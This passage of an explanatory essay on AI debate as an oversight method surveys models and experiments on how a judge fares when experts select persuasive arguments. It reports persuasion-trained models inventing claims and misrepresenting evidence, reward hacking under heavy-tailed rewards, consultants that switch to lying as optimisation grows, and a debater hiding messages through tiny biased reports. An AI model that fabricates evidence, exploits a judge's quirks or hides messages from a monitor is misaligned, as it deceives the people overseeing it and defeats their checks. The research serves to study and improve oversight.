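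Other distributions behave differently. The logistic distribution, which Elo ratings assume, has exponential tails, so the ratio of a true argument's chance of exceeding a high score to a false one's grows at first but never exceeds about 2.5. The correct side's chance of winning therefore levels off at 2.5/3.5, or 71 per cent. In a distribution with power-law tails, extreme scores are much more common and the ratio eventually shrinks toward 1, because half a σ of extra merit hardly matters compared with luck at extreme scores. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, a true argument is 2.0 times as likely as a false one to exceed 2σ but only 1.5 times as likely to exceed 4σ.

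| Noise (Δ/σ = 0.5) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 75% | 83% |
| Logistic (exponential tails) | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom (power-law tails) | 69% | 68% | 59% |

With power-law tails, accuracy keeps falling toward 50 per cent, and at N = 10,000 it is about 53 per cent.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for optimisation in general. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper's model, an output's reward is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is an independent error, and only outputs with rewards above a threshold are kept. If X has heavy tails and V has much lighter ones, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the kept outputs falls back to the average for all outputs, because the highest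 rewards go to outputs with the largest errors. If the tails of X are light enough and V has no upper limit, average quality instead increases without limit. In the debate model, truth has only two values, so quality cannot increase without limit, but the accuracies in the table follow the same pattern.

In RLHF, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The main result is that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward for an arbitrarily small penalty. It does this by behaving as before nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous reward.

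Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out whether real rewards have such tails. They had a chatbot write 16,000 texts, and one reward model's scores for them roughly followed a normal curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for inputs with extreme scores found none high enough to cause the problem. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small, the texts were not arguments for assigned sides, and the test measured total reward rather than the error alone. Kwa and colleagues also think error and quality are probably not independent in practice, although their positive results assume they are.

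Kwa and colleagues note that limiting how high the reward can go prevents the catastrophe. Converting scores to probabilities between 0 and 1 would set such a limit, but it would not help the judge in a debate, because the scores stay in the same order and the same argument still wins.

It would be hard to tell in advance which row of the table applies. Di Tillio and colleagues show that even unlimited selection leaves the judge uncertain when the noise has exactly exponential tails, but that the judge eventually learns the truth when the tails are very slightly thinner. A few hundred scores would not be enough to tell these cases apart. The difference matters less at the modest values of N that experiments use. The paper's theorems do not cover power-law tails.

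### When false arguments vary more

An expert defending the truth has to work with the facts, while one defending a falsehood may be able to invent them. Most inventions will be unconvincing, but a few may be very persuasive. Suppose σ is 1 for true arguments and 1.5 for false ones, with Δ = 1. With one argument per side, debate accuracy is Φ(1/√(1² + 1.5²)) = Φ(0.555), or 71 per cent.

As N grows, the larger spread helps the false side more. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the median best argument exceeds its side's average, so that Φ(z)^N = ½. The median best true argument then scores m + 1 + z and the median best false one scores m + 1.5z. They are equal at z = 2, and since Φ(2) = 0.977, this happens when

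N = ln 2 / −ln 0.977 ≈ 30

Debate accuracy is 56 per cent at N = 16, about 51 per cent at N = 30 and 28 per cent at N = 256. The average argument for the truth is still better than the average argument against it by the same margin as before, but the judge sees only the arguments selected to persuade.

An open consultant that commits to a side before writing, and knows only the two averages and spreads, tells the truth on every question when N is 27 or less and lies on every question when N is 28 or more. Designers who tested the procedure at N = 10 would see only honest answers and have no warning that more optimisation would make the consultant lie.

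If arguments for the truth vary more in persuasiveness than arguments for the false answer, selection helps the truth more than it does when the spreads are equal. Designers can influence these spreads by, for example, checking quotations. This removes many of the most convincing fabrications, so it should reduce the spread of false arguments more than that of true ones.

### Best-of-N with AI and human judges

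Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested selecting arguments for persuasiveness with the language models of the time in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset and were about science-fiction stories that only the experts could read. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A tool marked quotations that matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only those. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words in total, so that judges read about the same amount in each.

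GPT-4-Turbo was the expert in the main comparison. In each round, it wrote 16 arguments, and a preference model without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade.

| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human figures come from 21 people who each received 47 questions in the final phase. Letting them question the debaters between rounds did not improve their accuracy.

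Khan and colleagues also varied the amount of optimisation. They created 20 debaters from four language models, using different values of N and a second method in which a model criticises and rewrites its arguments. Debaters that won more often led the judge to more accurate verdicts when they debated copies of themselves. Every debater had a higher Elo rating when defending correct answers than incorrect ones, and the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because optimisation helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

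The debate results fit equal normal noise better than power-law tails or a larger spread for false arguments, at least up to N = 16. However, they do not show that arguments for the truth improved more than arguments for falsehoods. Bunching alone would widen the gap in ratings. In the model with Δ/σ = 0.5, the correct side's lead grows from 99 Elo points at N = 1 to 189 at N = 16, although Δ and σ for individual arguments never change. Alternatively, selection may have increased Δ, because more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations and there may be more good quotations supporting true answers. Much of the variation in persuasiveness also came from differences between language models rather than selection. Separating these explanations would require the judge's scores for all 16 arguments, including the ones the debaters discarded.

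The consultancy results are consistent with judges keeping their threshold too low, but the debate figures suggest that this applies much more to the AI judge than to people. People were 88 per cent accurate in debate. By the same d′ calculation as for the human judges of Michael and colleagues, that predicts 80 per cent accuracy in consultancy with the best threshold, and people scored 78 per cent. The AI judge was 76 per cent accurate in debate, which predicts 69 per cent in consultancy, but it scored 54 per cent. A threshold almost two standard deviations too low would explain the difference. The calculation is only approximate for selected arguments, and it ignores the effect of replies.

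Khan and colleagues offer another explanation for the decline in consultancy. RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so selection could improve the defences of incorrect answers more, by finding deceptive approaches. In the toy model, this would mean that false arguments vary more. But false answers also gain more under a fixed threshold, because the judge already accepted most of the true ones. With Δ/σ = 0.5, increasing N from 1 to 4 raises acceptance from 60 to 97 per cent for true answers and from 40 to 87 per cent for false ones. Calculating d′ from the acceptance rates at each N could distinguish the two explanations. It should rise if only the threshold is wrong, and fall if false arguments are catching up in persuasiveness.

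GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped improving beyond 16 arguments, which could mean that the tails are exponential. But Khan and colleagues made the model's writing more random when it generated 32 arguments, which may have made them worse. Even with normally distributed noise, going from 16 to 32 arguments would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points, roughly the margin of sampling error for 400 questions.

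In further tests, judges were most accurate when the experts could submit only quotations, and least accurate when they could submit only arguments. The experts' own words helped the wrong side more than the right side in both debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct. Their models had been trained to be honest, so the results may not carry over to models that try to deceive.

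### Juries that see only favourable evidence

Economists who study trials have asked a similar question, because each party in a lawsuit searches for evidence and shows the jury only what helps its case. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that ignores this selection, treating the evidence as a random sample, and that also begins with a bias toward one party. In the model, the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

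In the debate model, a judge's naivety can be harmless. At N = 16, a judge who believes that each expert wrote only one argument overestimates each side by 1.77σ, and the errors cancel when the judge compares the two sides. The initial bias doesn't cancel, but the parties' own choices can remove it, as a small contest shows.

Suppose that 70 per cent of all the available evidence favours the plaintiff. Each party pays 1 to examine an item and shows the jury only the helpful ones, so a helpful item costs the plaintiff 1/0.7 = 1.43 on average and the defendant 1/0.3 = 3.33. The two parties are disputing a sum of 1,000. If the jury counts P items for the plaintiff and D for the defendant, it awards the plaintiff a share P/(P + D). Each party keeps searching until another helpful item would cost more than it gains:

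1,000 × D/(P + D)² = 1/0.7

1,000 × P/(P + D)² = 1/0.3

Dividing the first equation by the second gives D/P = 0.3/0.7, so the plaintiff receives 70 per cent, which is the correct share. The solution is P = 147 and D = 63.

Now suppose the jury starts with a hunch in the defendant's favour worth 40 items. The two equations still hold for the totals, which now include the hunch, so the defendant stops after showing 23 items instead of 63. The plaintiff again receives 70 per cent, because the 40 items the defendant leaves out cancel the hunch.

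This fails if the hunch is too strong. If the hunch is worth 100 items, the defendant shows nothing, the plaintiff shows about 165, and the award is 62 per cent. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, confirm that the bias vanishes when both parties produce some evidence. However, they find that when parties can also decide whether to go to court, strong prejudice lowers the quality of the cases that plaintiffs bring and defendants contest. They also find that another form of bias generally does affect the outcome. If the jury in the example above has such a bias and counts each of the plaintiff's items as half an item, the plaintiff receives only 0.35/(0.35 + 0.3), or 54 per cent, however much is at stake.

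Best-of-N debate doesn't remove the judge's hunch, because the designer gives both experts the same N and the expert favoured by the hunch saves nothing by writing less. If the hunch is against the truth and outweighs the truth advantage, a larger N makes the verdict worse. The designer could cancel the hunch by giving the other expert a larger N, but would have to know which side the hunch favours. With normal noise and N = 16 for the favoured expert, the other expert needs about 53 arguments to offset a hunch of 0.5σ.

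A judge might also do better by reading every argument than by comparing each side's best. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that decides by the difference between each party's most favourable evidence with a neutral one that averages a sample, and find that neither is always better. The same is true in the noise model. With 16 arguments per side, Δ/σ = 0.5 and normal noise, averaging all the scores is right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for comparing each side's best argument. But if the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range, the noise in each side's best argument is very close to the top of that range, and comparing the two is right about 96 per cent of the time, while averaging is still right 92 per cent of the time.

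Parties can also select among interpretations of evidence that everyone has seen. In *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), each party proposes an explanation of the evidence and the damages that follow from it. If the court could always recognise the more likely explanation, both parties would have to propose the most likely one, because the opponent could beat anything more self-serving. When the court sometimes makes mistakes, each party has a reason to exaggerate, because a more extreme claim wins less often but gains the party more when it wins. If the evidence is such that exaggerating reduces one party's chance of winning less than the other's, the court's errors do not balance, and the average award favours the party with the more extreme and less likely explanation. This bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing explanations or as the amount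 of evidence grows.

The same could happen in debates about quantities, such as the probability that an AI system is safe, if the experts choose their own figures and are rewarded more for moving the judge further. Assigning two fixed answers in advance removes this incentive.

### Training an AI to persuade

Training can search much more widely than picking the best of 16 arguments, because it changes what the expert writes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies what models learn when they are trained only to change someone's mind. It cites earlier experiments in which models trained on human feedback became more deceptive.

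The experiment used records of 1,221 criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who stated the probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and was supposed to use nothing else, so the researchers could identify invented claims. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

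Training worked very well by that measure. The smaller prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's probability, which started at 10 per cent, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after it. But it also invented more than six claims per trial after training, up from about one. Across both models, the number of different misaligned strategies per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change belief, rose by more than 25 per cent. The models also invented more claims in two settings where they had not trained, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

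The expert invented at least one claim in 73 per cent of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly 100 per cent after training with a stubborn one. This suggests that raising the acceptance threshold, which restores accuracy in the best-of-N model, may teach the expert to lie more when it is done during training. The best-of-N model leaves out this effect because it assumes that the expert always draws from the same supply of arguments.

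Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 trials, adjusting for case difficulty, the model and its instructions. The strategies most closely associated with large changes in belief included misrepresentation, pressure and invention, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. These are correlations, so they do not prove that any one strategy changed the juror's mind. Since the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, training could reinforce whichever the model found first.

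The prosecutor had no opponent, so the experiment resembles a consultancy more than a debate. It also measured belief, not the accuracy of verdicts. An opponent with the same list of evidence could have pointed out the invented claims, so inventing them might not have helped the prosecutor. But a copy of the prosecutor might be a poor opponent. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, models with more training made more mistakes, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. Any given version of the model was nevertheless better at recognising invented claims as false when they came from later in training. This suggests that an opponent from before the training might catch inventions that the trained model no longer recognises.

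Wei and colleagues also tried to keep the persuasion honest. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help on its own. Combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a small number of honest examples and a penalty for dishonest strategies gave the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty. With all three, the small models achieved a balance similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The penalty requires someone to recognise dishonest strategies, which is easier with a fixed list of evidence than on questions where only the expert knows the facts.

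## Judges who can examine only part of the evidence

The models described so far give each argument its own score, although Khan objected that how convincing an argument is can depend on what the judge reads beside it. Kovařík and Carey don't use scores. Their judge calculates probabilities correctly and isn't swayed by vivid writing, but will consider only a fixed number of facts. The judge interprets each fact in light of the others that have come up.

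### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey call their model feature debate. A world is a long list of facts (features), each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number that depends on some of these facts, such as how likely a bridge is to be safe. Two debaters who know every fact each state an answer between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing facts until each has revealed N and the judge has heard 2N. A coin toss decides who goes first.

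The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is. The judge's final estimate is the average of the correct answer over all the worlds that still fit the facts. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins by the difference between the two answers' distances from it. If the estimate is 0.6, a debater who answered 0.7 is off by 0.1 and one who answered 0.2 is off by 0.4, so the first gains 0.3 and the second loses 0.3.

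Debaters in the model never lie about a fact, because the judge can check one fact per debate and a debater would lose if their opponent exposed a lie. But they choose which facts to reveal, and the judge's only error in reasoning is to treat those facts as if they had come up by chance.

Kovařík and Carey measure a debate by how far the winning answer can be from the truth when both debaters play as well as possible. They call the debate ε-truth promoting if this distance is never more than ε, and truth promoting if it is always zero. By default they consider the worst possible world, but they also define a version that averages over worlds.

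One debater always wants the judge's estimate to be high and the other wants it to be low. Write "low" for the final estimate when the debater who wants it low speaks last, and "high" for the final estimate when the other one does. Speaking last is never a disadvantage in this model, so low is at most equal to high. Lemma 8 in the paper shows that the best answers are exactly those between the two. A debater who answers outside this range loses, on average, half the distance to its nearer end if the opponent answers inside it. The debate's worst error is therefore

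max(|low − truth|, |high − truth|)

If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. Low and high then both equal the truth, and the debate is truth promoting (Proposition 9). The judge may have to examine up to twice as many facts as the answer depends on, because the honest debater must be able to prove the case alone.

### A true claim that takes too long to prove

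Suppose that a claim is true only if ten facts all hold, that each fact independently has a 50 per cent chance of holding, and that all ten do hold. The judge initially gives the claim a probability of 1/1,024. In a five-round debate, the debater defending the claim reveals five of the facts, and the opponent uses its five turns on irrelevant facts. The other five facts all hold with probability 1/2⁵, or 1/32, so the judge ends at about 3 per cent although the claim is true. The judge would reach 50 per cent after nine rounds and certainty after ten.

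Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. If one of the ten facts did not hold, the opponent could reveal it and settle the matter in one turn. They also prove that a debate one round too short can be as bad as no debate. When the answer depends on N + 1 facts and the debate has only N rounds, the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible.

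Such worlds may be rare. All ten coins land heads once in 1,024 times, and in every other world the opponent can show that the claim is false, so the average error in the example is less than 0.001. The danger is greater if the judge starts with the wrong probabilities. For example, a machine might have ten parts that each work 99 per cent of the time, while the judge thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of working. All ten parts work in 90 per cent of machines, but for each of these the judge ends up with a probability of 1/32 that they all work. A judge with the right starting probabilities would end up at 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent.

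A different burden of proof would also solve the problem. If the first debater could assert that all ten facts hold, and the opponent had to reveal one that fails or lose, a single turn would be enough. Feature debate doesn't allow this because debaters can only reveal facts one by one. Kovařík and Carey consider such broad claims, which commit a debater to something the opponent can attack, critical to the success of real debates.

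### Unstable debates and stalling

In other debates, the outcome stays uncertain until the end. For example, a lamp might have ten switches and be on when an odd number are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's estimate stays at 50 per cent until all ten positions are known, because the last switch could always reverse the answer. With fewer than ten rounds, either debater can keep the estimate at 50 per cent by refusing to reveal any switches. Both debaters do best by answering ½, which is wrong by ½ whether the lamp is on or off.

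Now suppose that each switch has only a 1 per cent chance of being up, but that in this world all ten are up. The judge starts out 9 per cent sure that the lamp is on. Learning that the first switch is up raises this to 92 per cent, the second lowers it to 7 and the third raises it to 93. Each time, the judge is confident that the remaining switches are down. In a five-round debate, the last speaker can always choose whether to reveal one more switch, so the judge ends below 10 per cent or above 90, depending on who speaks last.

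A dishonest debater can also use up the limited rounds by raising objections that take time to answer. Suppose a bridge is safe and an honest debater needs three facts to prove it. The opponent reveals that an inspector once reported a crack. Taken alone, this makes the bridge look unsafe, so the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that engineers repaired it. In a five-round debate, the honest debater has time for two such replies, and a third objection leaves too few turns to prove the bridge is safe. If each reply takes two facts, two objections are enough. If the opponent speaks last, even one may be enough, because the honest debater can't reply and may not have mentioned the repair earlier.

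Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for these failures by holding the debate in both orders. If the two resulting estimates differ by δ, the worst error is at least δ/2. For the lamp with ten raised switches, δ is more than 0.8, so the worst error is more than 0.4.

The test can show that a debate is bad, but a debate that passes may still be bad. In the example with ten coin-flip facts, the judge ends at 1/32 in either order, so the test does not detect an error of 31/32. The test also requires the debaters to argue again. Researchers at Meta found that AI judges rarely changed a verdict when two opposing arguments swapped places, but the arguments were already written, so neither side could take advantage of having the last word.

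### Evidence that adds up

Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as different people's answers to a questionnaire. Each fact then multiplies the odds of one answer by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. We can measure a fact's strength by how many times it doubles the odds, so a fact of strength 3 multiplies them by eight, and the strengths of different facts add up. Each debater reveals the strongest facts on its own side, the order of speaking makes no difference, and there is only one best answer.

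The remaining error depends on which facts the debaters leave out. In the first example below, the facts in favour have strengths 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and those against have strengths 2, 2 and 1. In the second, two facts of strength 3 are in favour and eight of strength 1 are against. The judge starts at 50 per cent in both.

| Rounds | Judge's estimate, first example | Judge's estimate, second example |
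|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 94% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 (all the evidence) | 89% | 20% |

A short debate leaves the judge too cautious in the first example. In the second, it leads the judge toward the wrong answer, because two striking facts outweigh many small ones until the judge has heard most of the small ones.

If debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose a yes-or-no debate has six rounds left, one side leads by a total strength of 5, and the trailing side's latest fact had a strength of ½. That side's remaining facts can add at most 6 × ½ = 3, so the verdict can no longer change.

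Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge who can take in only part of a fact at a time. A debater might first establish that a value is at least 0.5, then that it is at least 0.75, with each argument halving the remaining range. They assume that each fact affects the answer at most half as much as the one before it. If the answers in any two worlds differ by at most 1, N rounds guarantee an error of at most 1/2^√N, with √N rounded down. The error is therefore at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/32 after 25, even if the number of relevant facts is unlimited. This guarantee doesn't cover the claim about ten coin flips, because any one of its facts can overturn the answer.

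### Getting more out of two facts

The judge in feature debate learns nothing from a debater's choice of which facts to reveal. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) had shown with a smaller model that a judge who does learn from this choice can learn much more from the same number of facts. In that model, each of five facts supports one of two debaters, and the judge wants to side with the debater who has more facts in their favour. Debaters can reveal only facts that support them, and the judge has time to hear two in total.

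There are 32 possible worlds. If each debater reveals one fact and the listener counts them, every debate is a tie except in the two worlds where all five facts favour the same debater, because the other has nothing to reveal. A listener who breaks ties by tossing a coin makes 15 mistakes on average over the other 30 worlds.

Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the best rule for each kind of debate.

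| Who reveals the two facts | Fewest mistakes over 32 worlds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One debater reveals both | 4 | 88% |
| Each debater reveals one, at the same time | 5 | 84% |
| One debater reveals one, then the other replies | 3 | 91% |

When one debater speaks alone, the judge's best rule is to accept any two of the first three facts, or the fourth and fifth together. Accepting any two facts would cause ten mistakes, one for each world in which the speaker has exactly two.

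In the best debate with a reply, whether the reply succeeds depends on which fact it answers. A debater who opens with fact 1 loses only if the opponent replies with fact 2, while a debater who opens with fact 2 loses if the opponent replies with fact 3 or fact 5. The facts are independent and equally informative, but if the opponent doesn't give the expected reply, the listener infers that they couldn't.

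People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students which city they would cite in answer to evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, if they had equally good evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Half chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok has nothing to do with the question. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of another 62 students chose Brussels. The surveys were small and informal, and the rules that match people's intuitions are not the most accurate. A rule that an Asian city must answer an Asian city and a non-Asian city must answer a non-Asian city would cause seven mistakes.

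If debaters can make claims without proving them, the listener can avoid all mistakes. The first debater names three facts and claims that all three are favourable, and the opponent wins only by revealing that one of them is not. If the first debater has at least three favourable facts, they can name those safely. Otherwise they must include an unfavourable one, which the opponent can reveal. The listener needs to hear at most one fact.

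### Identifying a digit from a few pixels

Feature debate grew out of a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, which served as the judge, to recognise a digit from six non-black pixels chosen at random. In each debate, one player named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. The players took turns revealing pixels, which they could not lie about, until the judge had seen six. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits seemed more likely.

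A search program, not a neural network, chose the players' moves. Before each move, it simulated 10,000 ways the game could continue and consulted the judge at the end of each one. For every image, the honest player faced an opponent claiming each of the nine possible false digits, and the image counted as a success only if the honest player won all nine games.

| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
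| Random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate, liar doesn't have to name a digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar names a digit in advance | 88.9% | 85.2% |

Much of the improvement came from making the liar name a digit in advance. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge ends up believing any wrong digit, so it can switch from one lie to another as the pixels are revealed, and the honest player has more to refute. Speaking last was also a slight advantage, as in feature debate. With six pixels, the honest player won 90.4 per cent of the time when the liar started and 87.4 per cent when the honest player did.

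Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was especially easy. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could not reveal black pixels. That rule kept an honest player from ruling out an 8 by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke. It made the question unfair in Kovařík and Carey's sense, because it excluded the best evidence for one side.

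The team also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. One might truthfully claim that a spot is the cat's green eye, and the other might reply that it is a blade of grass. The first would then point out that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Eventually they would disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which one of them could reveal. In informal games, competent players found it very hard to lie successfully. This suggests that the debaters' arguments can make up for a judge's limited view, but the team did not run a formal experiment.

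### Was it the opponent or the choice of pixels?

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so the improvement might have come from having someone pick informative pixels rather than from having an opponent. A 2026 simulation addresses this by adding an open consultant, which also picks its own evidence. The image sets show digits, clothes, or everyday objects and animals. The researchers also made a second version of each set without the simplest visual differences between the classes. They divide each image into 36 squares, and the judge sees four of them.

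They began with a judge trained on random squares and varied how hard the expert searched for convincing ones. At full strength, the expert picked the best option every time. At lower strengths, it picked at random from a top fraction of the options, a method called quantilization. At zero strength, it picked all its squares at random.

The main measure was how often the expert itself named the right class. As the search became stronger, this rate fell for the consultant by 3.1 percentage points on the ordinary digits, by 22.8 on the altered ones, and by amounts in between on the other four image sets. In debate the rate hardly changed, and at full search strength it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than in consultancy.

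However, even at the strength where it did best, debate was never more than 2.9 points better than the zero-strength consultant. That consultant names the class the judge would find most likely on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four squares. It resembles the expert in Roger's first model, who cannot foresee the noise. The full-strength consultant can see how the judge would react to every set before it chooses, and it finds the few that happen to make a wrong class look certain. In debate, an opponent picks half of the squares, which prevents this. The researchers concluded that debate mainly stopped the expert from exploiting the judge's quirks and added little else.

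A second set of runs supports this explanation. Debate's advantage disappeared when the researchers kept training the judge on the evidence that experts actually selected, so that it learned not to trust misleading squares. On the ordinary digits, consultancy was right 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.4 to 94.1 per cent for debates in which each side moved once. Debates with four alternating moves did worse, at 88 to 89 per cent, and the researchers found no clear explanation. When the judge could see which class the expert had named, it learned to accept the expert's answer almost every time. The expert still had a reason to be honest, because the judge gave false claims lower scores often enough that most lies would not have benefited the expert.

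These results may not carry over to questions about texts. Averaging over random evidence helps with digits because four random squares usually favour the right one, but it would not help with a murder in a novel, where four random lines contain almost no evidence of who committed it. The judge also had very little to work out once it had seen the squares. Debaters' arguments may be more useful to a judge who has all the evidence but cannot work out what it implies. The researchers let experts attach a simple symbol to each square as a minimal kind of argument, but accuracy stayed almost the same.

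They also found a drawback to letting both debaters name the same answer, as the original proposal does. An opponent that could not beat the first debater's answer would copy it. Neither debater then had any reason to reveal useful squares, and a judge that had to classify the digit from the squares alone was right only 58 per cent of the time, slightly less than with random squares. When the opponent named its answer after all the squares were visible, the judge's accuracy rose to 88 per cent in two-move debates and 81 per cent in four-move debates.

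### When a few checks are worse than none

Another 2026 simulation found that giving the judge some direct access to the evidence can do harm. It used page-long descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge had not read it, but in some runs could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported particular statements. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters.

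| Checks allowed | Wrong verdicts, large judge | Wrong verdicts, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which is based on 39. With a single check, the large judge's increase from 6 errors to 28 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small judge's increase could be. The perfect score with 20 checks means little, since a judge with a 1.9 per cent error rate would get all 39 debates right nearly half the time.

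The transcripts suggest two reasons for the extra errors. About 60 per cent of the large judge's new mistakes began when it checked a true, or nearly true, statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The checking model should have replied that the text did not address this, but it answered "no", and the judge concluded that the honest debater was wrong. In about 80 per cent of the small judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and, when the answer was "yes", gave that debater too much credit.

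A judge who weighed the answers correctly would not have been misled so easily. Suppose the judge is 98 per cent sure of the honest side, or odds of 49 to 1. Suppose also that the checker says "no" to 90 per cent of false statements and 5 per cent of true ones, and that the statement is false if the honest side is wrong. A "no" then divides the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18, leaving them at 2.7 to 1, or 73 per cent, still in the honest debater's favour. For a judge who reasons like this, more evidence never lowers accuracy on average. Accuracy fell, so these judges did not reason like the one in feature debate, even though their access to the facts was similarly limited.

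The honest debater already won 98 per cent of the debates with the large judge when there were no checks, so checks could add little. A more careful checker would also have prevented some of the errors. But people who fact-check a debate are also tempted to think that confirming a detail confirms the conclusion.

### When rivals bring out all the facts

Economists have long studied how much a judge can learn from rivals who select their evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant, assuming that the parties' information could be verified. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows which facts matter and what the parties want. If the decision-maker doesn't think strategically or is poorly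 informed, competition is not enough in general. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition reduces the need for strategic thinking and prior knowledge.

For example, a used car might have five inspection reports, three good and two bad. A sophisticated buyer assumes that any report the seller doesn't show is bad, so the seller shows the three good ones. The buyer then infers that the other two are bad without hearing from anyone else. A naive buyer assumes that missing reports are about average, so the seller can profit by hiding the bad ones. A rival dealer who gains whenever the buyer thinks less of the car will then reveal them, and even the naive buyer will be fully informed. But if the rival is selling a car with the same two faults, neither dealer will mention them.

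The naive buyer learns the truth if, for every mistaken belief, someone would gain by correcting it and is able to do so. In a debate where one side's gain is the other's loss, one debater always stands to gain from the correction. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters may keep quiet about each other's faults if the designers drop this zero-sum rule, for example by rewarding both debaters when both answers look good. The debaters also need enough time to make the correction. Their result that N rounds are enough for N facts applies to a naive judge when the debaters have that time, and the claim about ten coin flips shows what happens when the debate ends too early.

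### Honest debaters with a second aim

The debaters' opposed interests protect the judge only on the question that decides who wins. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debater who wins honestly but also wants to influence what the judge believes about another question. For example, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause.

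For example, suppose that the bridge has six defects, three cases of rust and three design faults, and that any three are enough to prove it unsafe. A naive judge initially thinks poor maintenance and poor design are equally likely causes. Rust would make up three-quarters of the defects if the cause were poor maintenance and one-quarter if it were poor design. Hearing about all six defects would leave the judge at 50 per cent for poor maintenance. If the debater mentions only the three cases of rust, each multiplies the odds of poor maintenance by three, and the judge ends at 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, and every statement was true. The opponent, who has to argue that the bridge is safe, gains nothing by mentioning the three design faults.

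Holland and colleagues prove a related result for a formal debate about a long computation with random steps. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next digit is a 1, and a random draw with that probability then sets the digit. The other debater can challenge a report that seems wrong, and the judge checks only that report. Because all estimates contain some random error, an honest challenger has to ignore small differences. The first debater can therefore shift every report slightly upward to send one hidden message, or slightly downward to send another.

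A small enough shift changes the debater's chance of winning by less than one and a half percentage points. But the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the message is fully revealed. The theorem allows a shift of 0.0004 for the least error-sensitive computations it covers. With that shift, and steps that are otherwise fair coin tosses, someone who counted the 1s could guess the message correctly 60 per cent of the time after 100,000 steps and 98 per cent of the time after 6.25 million.

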